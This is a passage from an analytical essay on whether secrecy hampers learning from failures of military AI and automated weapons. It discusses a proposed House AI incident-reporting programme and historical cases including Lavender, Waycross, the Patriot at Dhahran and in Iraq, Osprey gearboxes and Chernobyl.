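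Investigators would need evidence as well as reports. The programme would have to include a way to get timely access to logs, system data and information about the model. That could help with AI that a company runs as a service, though the text does not specify whether the Pentagon could demand logs that a contract leaves with the company. Section 1513 of the package would have the Pentagon set rules on "auditability" for autonomous weapons and for AI that influences decisions about force. If those rules required systems to keep adequate logs, investigators would have more evidence.

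The official would then sort each incident or vulnerability into one of three levels:

| Level of response | What the proposal requires |
|---|---|
| Whole department | A written plan to correct the problem, and confirmation that its measures are in place before anyone continues to use the system in operations; the official also coordinates any other response |
| One programme | The official coordinates whatever response seems appropriate, such as repairs, new tests or limits on use |
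| Local | Nothing beyond recording and sorting the report |

The requirement at the top level is stricter than any of the American reporting laws for civilian AI described earlier, which mainly make companies tell the state what happened. But it requires someone to confirm only that the repair has been made, not that it works. It also applies only if the official decides that a fault concerns the whole department, which is easy to misjudge when a report comes from one unit and nobody yet knows that others use the same component.

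Wiley thinks companies may hesitate to show the Pentagon unfinished models if every weakness could become a formal report. The firm advises defence contractors, so it is alert to burdens on them, but the concern is reasonable because an engineer who expects a long inquiry after each early failure may show only what already works. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by treating faults in prototypes more lightly than faults in deployed systems, but the House text covers development and testing as well as operations.

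### Compartments and outsiders

The proposal would require the Pentagon to protect classified information in the reports it receives. It does not mention compartments such as special access programs. Read literally, the duty to report covers AI inside them, because there is no exemption. But the official's staff could not read the details without being added to each program's access list. The Pentagon might set up a separate channel for these cases. The people looking for patterns would then need access to both to notice that a secret weapon and an ordinary office tool had failed in the same way.

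This gap is likely to matter more over time, because Section 1521 of the same package requires the Pentagon to plan better networks for Top Secret and special access work, including more computing power for AI.

People outside the Pentagon would get little directly from the programme. The company that trained a model would have no right to learn that a military copy had failed, unless its own staff had made the report. The proposal also gives no access to allies or independent researchers. The official could warn them, since the text calls for sharing lessons "as appropriate", but would not have to.

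Congress's defence committees would receive a report each year from 2027 to 2031 covering the number of incidents, the main trends and the Pentagon's response. The report would have to be unclassified, though it could have a classified annex. The public might still not see it, as happened with GAO's F-35 review and the weapons-test reports. Lawmakers could avoid another dispute by requiring the Pentagon in the bill to publish the unclassified part.

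The proposal is not yet law. MeriTalk reported that the full committee approved the defence bill, including the AI reporting programme, in June by 44 votes to 12. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The House had allowed votes on 320 amendments, so its final wording may differ from the subcommittee's May text. A week before the House passed the bill, the Senate failed to start debate on its own version.

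Negotiators were still working on a compromise defense bill in late November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections, and *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain. The main disputes are about the size of the budget and military action against Iran, not AI. If the outgoing Congress does not finish by early January, the bill lapses and the next Congress must start again. Since the 1970s, these acts have become law on average 45 days after the financial year began, so delay alone is not a bad sign.

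### What outsiders know about targeting aids

Without a public reporting system, outsiders have learned about the errors of targeting aids mainly from leaks. The best-known case involves an Israeli system called Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of it in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants whom the army might bomb.

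According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections before it approved wide use of the lists, and found that about 90 per cent were correct. If the same rate held for all 37,000, some 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. This is a rough estimate, because the sample may not have resembled the full list. The officers said the system sometimes picked out police, relatives of militants, or people who had acquired a militant's old phone. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

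Armies often study a strike afterwards to find out whom it killed. The officers who spoke to Abraham said that the Israeli army, to save time, had dropped this check for most of the junior militants Lavender identified. If they are right, the army knew roughly how often the system was wrong at the start but had no regular way to find out whether it was getting worse, which it would have needed to know to correct the problem.

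The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The Guardian later reported on a recorded 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find members of armed groups in Gaza, with humans making the decisions. The lecture makes the general account more plausible, but it does not confirm the error rate or the 20-second checks. Outsiders cannot test those claims because neither the army nor the sources have published the sample. People who leak may also be unusually troubled by what they saw, and their experience may not be typical.

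American forces have been more open about using AI, though not about its mistakes. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said publicly that his forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data, and that humans always made the final decisions about what to strike.

By then, people were asking whether AI had contributed to a missile strike on a girls' primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. Iranian officials said the strike killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers had apparently drawn up the target using outdated intelligence about a neighbouring naval base, which had once included the school building. Officials told the newspaper that human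 error was a more likely cause than new technology.

That explanation is plausible, and the March reporting did not establish that an AI tool had recommended the school. The case is still relevant to AI, because a program that searches a database for targets will repeat an outdated entry as readily as a tired officer will, and can do so much faster. Other commands that use the same intelligence would need to know which records were out of date and why nobody had checked them. They could learn this from a classified report if the investigators sent it to them.

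## How much of the silence protects security, and how much protects reputations?

When officials classify the report on a failure, outsiders cannot verify the officials' reasons. The best evidence about motives therefore comes from failures whose details later became public through declassification, leaks or television footage.

### The bomber at Waycross

On 6 October 1948 a US Air Force B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the aircraft crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the thirteen people on board. Three of the dead were civilian engineers, whose widows sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force at first refused because its regulations kept such reports private. After the judge ruled against it, the Secretary of the Air Force added that the aircraft had been on a secret mission with confidential equipment.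 The government would not show the report even to the judge, so he awarded the widows $225,000.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court overturned that judgment by six votes to three, also without reading the report. The majority saw a reasonable danger that the report would mention the secret equipment. The widows settled for $170,000. Their case established the modern "state secrets privilege", which the US government still uses to keep evidence out of court.

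The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, according to the ABA Journal. Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found it through an internet search in 2000. The investigators thought the fire had probably started at breaks in an exhaust part. *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B 29 crash* recounts that they thought a failure to carry out required technical orders might have made it worse, and that they did not consider the aircraft safe for flight. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the papers show negligence by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. The papers contained almost nothing about the electronics.

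The families went back to court, accusing the Air Force of fraud, and lost. In *Herring v. United States*, Judge Aldisert (2005) held that the Air Force could truthfully have meant to protect the workings of the bomber as well as the equipment inside it. The ruling depended heavily on how he read the Secretary's objection to disclosing the aircraft's mission or information about "its operation". Aldisert took "its" to refer to the aircraft, as the widows' own lawyers had done in the 1950s. The trial judge had also found that details of the bomber's faults and the Air Force's remedies could have helped an enemy. This was plausible because Soviet engineers were building a copy of the B-29 at the time.

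Louis Fisher rejects this defence in his Senate testimony, *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*. Newspapers had reported the day after the crash that the aircraft was testing secret equipment. He argues that if the squadron's name or the flying altitude was sensitive, the judge could have removed it and given the widows the rest. Aldisert's ruling does not refute this, because he had to decide whether the Air Force had deliberately deceived the court, which requires very clear proof, not whether the secrecy had been necessary.

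The Department of Justice's later brief, *Herring v. United States*, weakens the security argument in one respect, because it acknowledges that there is no sign that B-29 engine fires, or the crashes they caused, were classified in the 1950s. But it also gives reasons to doubt a simple cover-up. The Air Force had offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified, including the cause of the accident. And in the Supreme Court, the government had devoted only a few pages to military secrets. It mainly argued that officials could withhold any document in the public interest, and that witnesses would speak less freely if accident reports became public.

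The Air Force may therefore have cared most about a general rule against releasing accident reports. Such a rule protects honest witnesses as well as a negligent base commander. In this case, the rule kept a useful lesson from the engineers' employer, which had to decide whether to put more of its staff on military test flights. The Air Force already knew about the hazard, since it had issued the technical orders before the crash.

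### How many Scuds did the Patriot stop?

The engine fire at Waycross was at least an undisputed failure. After the 1991 Gulf War, the two sides could not agree on whether a weapon had worked. Iraq had fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot batteries, which can engage incoming missiles automatically, had tried to shoot them down. The official success rate fell several times over the next eighteen months:

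| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President George H. W. Bush | Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged |
| Later in 1991 | US Army | Success against more than 80 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent in Israel |
| April 1992 | US Army | More than 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent in Israel |
| September 1992 | GAO, Congress's auditor | Strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 per cent of engagements |

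These figures do not all measure the same thing. An Army general told Congress that "intercepted" in Bush's claim meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. The auditors' 9 per cent counts only the engagements with the best evidence of success, so the other 91 per cent did not necessarily fail.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had once advised the Pentagon, doubted the early claims. He began with public reports from Israel, where damage on the ground did not seem to fall after the Patriots went into action. He and a colleague, George Lewis, then studied television footage of the engagements frame by frame. They compared the position of each Patriot's fireball with the path of the Scud and looked for an explosion where the Scud came down. They concluded that the Patriots had destroyed very few warheads and possibly none.

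Lewis and Postol (1993) acknowledged that their method had limits. American television shows 30 frames a second, and a Scud falling at about two kilometres a second moves more than 60 metres between frames. The tapes could therefore show a miss of several hundred metres, but not reliably how close a near miss had been. Knowing where each warhead landed would have helped them work out the distances, but most of those locations were still classified. Secrecy made their analysis less accurate and so easier for critics to attack.

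Postol published his first analysis, which covered ground damage, in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1991–92. Pentagon security officials then told him that it contained classified information. He replied that he had used only public sources. *Placebo Defense*, a scholarly account that is sharply critical of missile-defence advocates, describes the episode as an attempt to classify the work after publication, accompanied by intimidation. It calls secrecy an "epistemic club" in the debate, because people with access to the classified data could use it to dismiss those without.

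Officials had a possible argument under the American rule that a collection of harmless facts can be classified. But Iraq could already read the article in a library. The accusation mainly affected Postol because, like anyone who has held a security clearance, he had a lasting duty not to discuss classified information.

The Army had also released the favourable success rates while keeping the studies behind them secret. If disclosing a success rate would have helped Iraq, the president should not have announced one. He did have a reason to sound confident during the war, though it no longer applied by 1992. The United States wanted to keep Israel out of the war, and Israelis who trusted the Patriot were less likely to demand retaliation.

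A panel of physicists later reviewed the dispute in *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (1999). They found an "absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores and the scores from the videotapes, and considered most of the technical objections to the video analysis weak. They thought the Army should have used the tapes in its own studies. They noted that nobody in the dispute, including the Army, had asked for a closed session to explain their findings. Someone with decisive secret evidence would presumably have wanted to show it to the panel. But the review was lopsided, because the panel could examine the critics' work in full but only the public parts of the Army's.

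Robert Stein of Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, replied with two co-authors in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*. They argued that Postol and Lewis had defined success so strictly that they would almost certainly find total failure. They also considered the argument irrelevant to the present system, which had been through two major upgrades since the war. The upgrades suggest that a military can exaggerate a weapon's performance in public while its engineers work on the weaknesses in private. Israel had its own evidence from the ground, and Moshe Arens, its defence minister during the war, later said that very few interceptions had succeeded.

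### Anduril's boats and drones

Reporters have been the main source of information about more recent failures of autonomous systems. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal and Reuters described a series of problems with equipment from Anduril, an American company whose Lattice software controls drones and drone boats. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the press coverage, gives the main events:

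- During a US Navy exercise, drone boats running Lattice stopped responding to commands and became a hazard to other vessels. A Navy report warned of an extreme risk and possible loss of life if nobody corrected the problems.
- Two of the company's Altius drones crashed in US military tests. One fell 8,000 feet.
- A test of an anti-drone system started a large fire.
- Ukrainian forces stopped using some of the company's drones, which crashed and were vulnerable to electronic jamming.

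The boats failed off California in May, and the public heard about it roughly six months later. This was separate from the July collision between two other companies' boats. In both cases the Navy had told its own people something before the press reported the incident, but it had not published an account that another builder could use.

Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of development, and that engineers test equipment to find out what breaks. This is a good answer to news coverage of a crashed prototype. A company that never fails a test is probably not testing hard enough, and one that expects a scandal after each crash may test less. A boat that stops when it loses contact may even be working as designed, although it still endangers the vessel behind it.

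The reply is less convincing about Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones in combat. It also leaves open who learns from a failed test besides Anduril's engineers and the Navy team that was there. Taiwan's armed forces had received Altius drones in August 2025, three months before the press reported the two crashes. They continued with their purchase, according to Taiwanese news stories in the OECD's collection. A customer in that position has an interest in knowing why the drones crashed, whether or not the cause affects its own version.

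Anduril and its customers have one strong security reason for silence. If Russian jamming makes a drone crash, a published account of the weakness could help Russia improve the jamming, because Russia knows what signals it sends but may not know which of them worked. That argument applies to the details of the radio link. It is much weaker for a boat that ignored its operators' commands during a friendly exercise, because no enemy was jamming the boat.

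### Trade secrets

A manufacturer can treat its source code, test data and failure analyses as trade secrets. American freedom-of-information law exempts confidential commercial information from release. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2019, an agency no longer has to show that disclosure would substantially harm the company's competitive position. The exemption usually applies if the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private. This test is easier to meet than the one for classification.

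Commercial secrecy can therefore outlast military secrecy. Even if the Pentagon declassified a crash report, it might still have to black out the pages that explain the software fault. Commercial secrecy can also keep information from the Pentagon itself. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, questions whether the department has the data it needs to assess proprietary systems and monitor their performance. The report raises this as a concern and does not count the contracts in which the department has lacked such data.

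The government's rights to a weapon's technical data depend partly on who paid to develop it. When the government funds the development, it usually gets broad rights. When a company develops a product with its own money and sells it to the military, as newer defence firms often do, the government may get much narrower rights. This saves taxpayers money at the start, but it can leave crash investigators dependent on the manufacturer, as with AI that the Pentagon buys as a service.

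An older dispute shows how military and commercial secrecy can combine to prevent anyone from establishing why a project failed. In 1988 the Navy ordered a stealth aircraft, the A-12, from General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. It cancelled the project in 1991, after delays and rising costs, and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The companies replied that the government had withheld helpful knowledge about stealth from other secret programmes. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided that courts could not settle the dispute without exposing state secrets, so it left each side with the money it already had. The government therefore lost the chance to recover the $1.35 billion in court, which suggests that officials sometimes invoke secrecy even when it works against them.

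### What each person stands to lose

A commander, a programme official and a contractor can all favour silence about the same failure for different reasons. The commander is responsible for the unit's mistakes and may also need the system, which the reporting scheme proposed in the House could take out of use. A commander who expects to fight next month might prefer a flawed drone to none. Commanders also have the best security argument for silence, since their own troops would suffer if an enemy learned of the weakness.

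The office that buys a weapon has to defend its budget in Congress every year. Its staff know the system well enough to judge which faults an enemy could exploit, but they also know which faults could get the programme cancelled. The contractor worries about its next sale, its investors and its competitors. Silence benefits the office, its staff and the contractor immediately, while disclosure mainly benefits people in other units and companies.

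None of this requires bad faith, since the official who marks a document often just wants to avoid trouble. Releasing a real secret can end a career, but officials seldom have reason to fear the penalties that Obama's order also allows for deliberately classifying too much. An official who is in doubt is therefore safer copying the strictest marking. Much of the silence may only spare officials the risk of a wrong decision, without protecting the country or anyone's reputation.

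Official reviews fit this explanation fairly well. In 1997 a bipartisan commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the government used classification too often to keep the public from understanding how it made policy. In 2004 Carol Haave, a Pentagon official responsible for security, estimated at a House hearing that perhaps half of all classified information did not need its marking. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's practices in 2013 and found some overclassified documents, but did not believe that officials had marked them to hide wrongdoing or prevent embarrassment. Feinberg's October 2026 memo blamed outdated procedures.

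In 1971 Erwin Griswold, the government's chief advocate, warned the Supreme Court that publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would gravely endanger the country. In 1989, as Fisher recounts, he wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat" from their publication. He thought officials who classified documents worried mainly about embarrassment. His admission carries some weight because he had made the original argument himself, but it is still one man's judgement about other people's motives.

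A Canadian case is a better test because a judge compared the government's claims with the actual text. A commission was investigating how the United States came to send Maher Arar, a Canadian citizen, to Syria, where he was tortured. The Canadian government wanted to keep parts of the commission's findings secret. A court allowed the release of most of the disputed passages, according to testimony that Fisher cites from Kent Roach, a law professor who advised the commission. The court withheld some passages, so the government's objections were not baseless. The case concerned intelligence and the police, and a description of a weapon's fault might be harder to release safely.

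### The files nobody has opened

The cases outsiders can examine are probably not typical. Loether found the Waycross report because she was looking for information about her father. Postol and Lewis had their videotapes because Scuds fell on cities where many television crews were working. The Navy's drone-boat problems became public because someone thought them important enough to tell a reporter. Embarrassing failures attract relatives, critics and leakers, so they are likely to be overrepresented among these cases.

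Appeals have the same problem. An American panel of officials from several agencies hears appeals from people who were refused a document. It has released more information from most of the documents it has considered, but people tend to appeal against the refusals that look weakest. If the Pentagon is hiding a fault that would let an enemy disable a whole fleet of drones, records of that fault will be among the last that officials declassify, and a conscientious insider would be reluctant to leak them.

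Old secrets also look trivial with age, so a later judge may dismiss one that mattered. In 2005 Aldisert thought it nearly impossible to determine what a Soviet spy would have valued half a century earlier. A judge who cannot rule out a danger may also make the opposite mistake and accept almost any claim of one. Someone with the necessary clearance who read the Waycross report in 1950 could have avoided both mistakes, but the government would not let the trial judge read it.

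To estimate fairly how often reputation is the real motive for secrecy, reviewers with security clearance from outside the programmes would need to read a random sample of accident and incident files. They would have to do this while the files were still sensitive, and judge how an enemy could use each withheld fact. The 2013 inspector general's review came closest, but it covered classified documents in general. No comparable public review covers failures of autonomous systems, and officials have made outside checks harder by restricting access to 25 years of weapons-test reports.

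## Does secrecy let the same fault recur in one deployment after another?

No fair sample of accident files is available, so the evidence has to come from a few failures that investigators have described in detail. Most involve older technology than today's AI, and some involve machines that human crews fully controlled. They are still worth comparing because in each case several groups used the same design and could have learned from each other.

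A case supports the claim that secrecy lets faults recur only if the same fault appeared more than once, someone understood it before the later failure, and secrecy kept that knowledge from people who could have acted on it. The last condition is hard to establish because knowledge can fail to spread even without secrecy. In 1974, United Airlines knew about a hazard on the approach to Dulles airport and TWA did not, although no secrecy law prevented United from sharing its warning.

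### A simple model

Suppose several military units use the same faulty component. Each time it fails, there is a probability q that someone recognises a design fault instead of blaming the operator or the weather. If all the units share what they learn, it takes an average of 1/q failures to reveal the fault, or five if q is 0.2.

Now divide the units into k equal groups that keep secrets from each other. When one group recognises the fault, its finding reaches each other group with probability s. A group that does not hear about it must discover the fault for itself, which takes another 1/q failures on average. Its earlier failures do not help, because nobody understood them. The expected total is:

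(1/q) × [1 + (k − 1)(1 − s)]

With five groups and q still at 0.2, the totals are:

| Chance that the finding reaches each other group (s) | Calculation | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × (1 + 4 × 1) | 25 |
| 0.5 | 5 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) | 15 |
| 1 | 5 × (1 + 4 × 0) | 5 |

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any weapon. The formula assumes that failures are independent, that every group has the same chance of recognising the fault, that a group repairs its systems perfectly as soon as it knows, and that only the first group to discover the fault warns the others. If later discoverers also gave warnings, the middle total would be lower than 15.

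Secrecy could also change q. If fewer people see each failure, or the investigator cannot get the logs, the fault is more likely to go unrecognised. Halving q to 0.1 doubles every total in the table. But a cleared specialist with complete data might recognise a fault sooner than many outsiders with only a video clip.

Immediate repair is the least realistic assumption. A single group with no internal secrets might recognise a fault after five failures but take so long to install the fix that ten more happen. It would then suffer 15 failures, as many as the five groups that lose half their findings. Repeated failures therefore do not by themselves show that secrecy was responsible. An investigator also has to find out who knew about the fault, when they knew, and what stopped them from acting.

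### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced this failure to the way the battery's computer kept time. Nobody claimed an interception at Dhahran, so the failure is separate from Postol's dispute with the Army over how many Scuds the Patriots stopped.

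The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a Scud would be next, the computer had to convert this count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. It cut off the rest, which made its value for one tenth too small by about 0.0000000954. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, also describes this truncation and notes that the error grew in proportion to the time on the clock. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error after that time was:

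3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

The Patriot's radar searched for the Scud inside a calculated area called the range gate. GAO calculated that a clock lag of a third of a second would have shifted the gate by 687 metres, which implies that the missile was travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. A steady lag would do little harm if it affected two clock readings equally, because it would cancel when one was subtracted from the other. The program was therefore presumably combining lagging times with more accurate ones.

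Israeli crews had noticed the problem two weeks earlier:

| Date in February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift in the range gate after eight hours |
| 16 | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 | The office warns users that very long run times could cause a shift, but does not specify how long |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks; the battery has been running for more than 100 hours |
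| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

The office already had enough information to tell crews how long they could run a Patriot before restarting it. The system would lose track of a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 per cent. If the gate shifted by 20 per cent in eight hours, it would reach 50 per cent in about 20 hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so a crew that knew the limit could have avoided the problem by restarting in time, until the new software came. Officials did not calculate the limit. They assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long, since the Army had designed it to stay in one place for only a few hours.

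Secrecy does not explain much of this. The Israeli finding reached the right engineers in another country, and they released a fix five days later. The new software took another ten days to arrive because the Army had to arrange transport during the war. The Israelis had the data because they attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had recorders too, but decided not to use them because the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly.

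Officials told GAO that they left out the details, including the fact that a Patriot could not track Scuds after 20 hours, because they thought users did not need them. The Army did have a good reason not to broadcast the 20-hour figure, since an enemy would certainly have wanted to know it, but a secret message to the batteries could have included it without telling Iraq.

The Army did not keep the cause of the Patriot failure secret for long. In May 1991, a short Los Angeles Times item, *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, relayed reports that Army investigators had concluded that a computer failure was responsible. GAO published an account in February 1992 with enough detail for any programmer to learn from it.

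### Allied aircraft over Iraq

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft. They hit the first, a British Tornado, on 22 or 23 March 2003 (published accounts differ), killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

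Soldiers had approved both fatal launches, so the Patriots were not acting fully autonomously. But the crews had relied on the computer, which misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a finding that the operator in the F/A-18 case approved the computer's recommendation without checking the available information himself.

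The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers, to investigate. The full report remains secret, but the board released a summary with three pages of text (Defense Science Board, 2005). The board blamed a poor system for identifying friendly aircraft, weak links between air-defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. In a month of combat, the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles while allied aircraft flew 41,000 missions, so even a very small chance of mistaking an aircraft for a missile was dangerous.

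The identification system sends a coded challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The panel wrote that the system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and said it "remains puzzled" by the lack of a lasting fix. The summary, which has three pages of text, does not explain what was wrong with the system or how often it failed. It also does not name the two aircraft that the Patriots shot down or explain why the computer misclassified each one. The summary warns that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it does not explain why the data were missing.

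An appendix lists a March 2004 briefing on a "Ban on Data In and Out of Theater" (the war zone), but the summary never discusses the ban, which may bear directly on secrecy. The ban would be important evidence if it stopped Patriot batteries from receiving information about friendly aircraft, or stopped engineers at home from receiving data about the first accident. The briefing's title alone does not show whether the ban did either, or whether security was the reason for it.

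Britain held its own inquiry into the Tornado and published some of what the American summary left out. According to Brookings, the British investigators found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to contact their headquarters by radio through another battery and could not see the full airspace picture. The investigators also criticised the rules for classifying targets and firing. British officials evidently did not think these findings too dangerous to publish, although the American report may contain more sensitive details about the radar and its software.

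The people responsible for the Patriot already knew about some of its weaknesses. Philip Coyle, a former director of the Pentagon's independent test office, told Government Executive that tests in the early 1990s had found problems in identifying friendly aircraft (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). He said fixing them "clearly was not a priority". In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, cites Paul Scharre's finding that testers had also identified the risk of the Patriot mistaking aircraft for radar-seeking missiles. Nobody had corrected the problem or included it in the crews' training.

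The knowledge did not reach the soldiers who needed it, but there is no public evidence that classification was the reason. The soldiers' own army had the test results and could have trained them in secret. It is even harder to blame secrecy for the failure to repair the identification system, because people saw it malfunction in exercise after exercise.

The Army did learn from the deaths fairly quickly. A briefing to spread lessons from the war was ready by July 2003. Crews now engage aircraft only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire, but still typically use automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Outsiders have less chance to judge later versions of the system. In 2013 DOT&E, the test office, reported publicly that new Patriot software did better against some threats and worse against others, but put the details in a classified report.

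### The Osprey's gearboxes

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Human crews fly it, but the way it is used is close to the arrangement in the model, because three services operate versions of the same aircraft under separate safety procedures. In 2025 the Marine Corps had 348, the Air Force 52 and the Navy 29. Four crashes since 2022 have killed 20 people.

The deadliest crash was in November 2023, when an Air Force Osprey went down off Japan, killing all eight people on board. A gear had broken in the gearbox that carries engine power to one of the rotors. Impurities in the steel were known to crack such gears. The Navy's aviation command counted 22 cases since 2006, including three in which the gear failed completely, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). The office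 that manages the aircraft for all three services did not formally accept the overall risk until March 2024, four months after the crash.

The office had made earlier assessments of the gearbox but had not told the units flying the aircraft what it found. In *Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress, Moldafsky (2026) explained that this limited the services' chances to change their guidance and training. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that the pilot kept flying despite several warnings. A crew who knew how earlier gears had failed might have landed sooner, which might have saved lives even without a stronger gear.

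GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found that the US military services did not actively share hazard and accident reports with each other's Osprey units. From 2020 to 2025 they held no joint conference on the aircraft and its emergency procedures. A Marine officer told the auditors that people relied on "underground" sharing. An Air Force officer relied on friends in other units for information, and a Navy officer said that requests for Air Force information had to go through two safety centres.

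Restrictions on information were partly responsible for this. The Navy's review found that the services did not have unrestricted access to each other's safety data, and the Air Force officer complained that lawyers could become involved in accident investigations. Such legal caution can discourage people from sharing information even when the rules permit it. But the procedures for landing an Osprey in an emergency were not secret, and holding a conference did not require declassifying anything.

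Much of the Osprey's trouble came after someone had recognised the danger. By June 2025 the programme office had 28 unresolved risks specific to the aircraft, with a median age of about nine years. Moldafsky attributes the delays to changing priorities, lack of money, difficult engineering and poor communication with units. Defense One (2025) adds that the three services had different missions and tolerated different levels of risk. The clutch that contributed to a fatal Marine Corps crash in June 2022 continued to cause trouble after attempts to redesign it, because engineers did not fully understand how it failed.

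Congress also had difficulty getting information and was still waiting for documents about the gearboxes in June 2024 (Copp, 2024, *Congress still waiting on Osprey crash, safety documents from Pentagon*). The later public reports had some effect. The services held a joint review of the aircraft in January 2026 and set up a forum for their leaders (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026, *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix*). The Pentagon accepted all five of GAO's recommendations but had not completed any of them by July.

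New gearboxes made from purer steel began to arrive in January 2026, at 12 a month. A Marine general told Congress that every Osprey would have them by 2027. Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades* gives the Marine Corps' target as January 2033. Each aircraft needs two, so equipping 429 aircraft would take about six years at the present rate, which fits the later date much better. Crews will therefore fly with the old gears for years after everyone involved has learned about the fault.

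### The emergency button at Chernobyl

The Soviet RBMK reactor is a stronger case for the claim that secrecy lets the same fault recur. It was a civilian power reactor, not an autonomous weapon, but it came out of a nuclear industry with military habits of secrecy. More than a dozen were running when one exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986.

An operator who pressed the emergency button expected control rods to move into the core, absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. Each rod had a graphite section below its absorbing part. When a rod started from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so for a few seconds the shutdown system could increase the power there.

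In 1983, engineers starting up a new RBMK reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania observed that, under some conditions, pressing the emergency shutdown button could at first increase the reactor's power. According to INSAG-7, a 1992 report by experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, the chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and said he would change the design, but he did not. The plants did not adopt the new operating rules he recommended either. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. At Chernobyl, the operators brought the reactor into almost exactly those conditions without knowing about the effect.

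In 1975, an accident at an RBMK reactor near Leningrad had already damaged fuel and revealed related weaknesses. Operators elsewhere learned little about it. The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that made Soviet nuclear weapons, while a different ministry ran Chernobyl, so the information would have had to pass between the two, and Soviet officials tightly controlled such exchanges.

This case at least partly meets every condition for the claim. The weakness had appeared before, specialists understood it, and the operators did not know about it. But the designer's letter suggests that concealment by Moscow, the usual explanation, is not the whole explanation. Some plant managers received a warning and left their instructions unchanged, which can happen without secrecy. Secrecy made that failure more dangerous because operators could not read about the problem anywhere else, and no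 independent regulator or journalist was likely to press the designer to keep his promise.

After the Chernobyl explosion, Soviet officials told foreign experts that the operators were mainly to blame, and the experts' first report largely followed that account. INSAG-7 corrected this six years later by placing much more of the blame on the reactor's design. Meanwhile, Soviet engineers modified the control rods in the other RBMKs, and none has had a comparable accident since. The industry could therefore repair a fault while its government was still giving the public a misleading explanation.

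### Secret submarines with a good safety record

American nuclear submarines show that secrecy does not always let faults recur. In April 1963 the *Thresher* sank with all 129 people on board. The Navy's court of inquiry thought that a pipe had probably burst, and that the submarine had then lost power and been unable to surface. Much of the inquiry's record remained secret for more than half a century, but within months of the sinking the Navy had started a programme called SUBSAFE to prevent another such loss.

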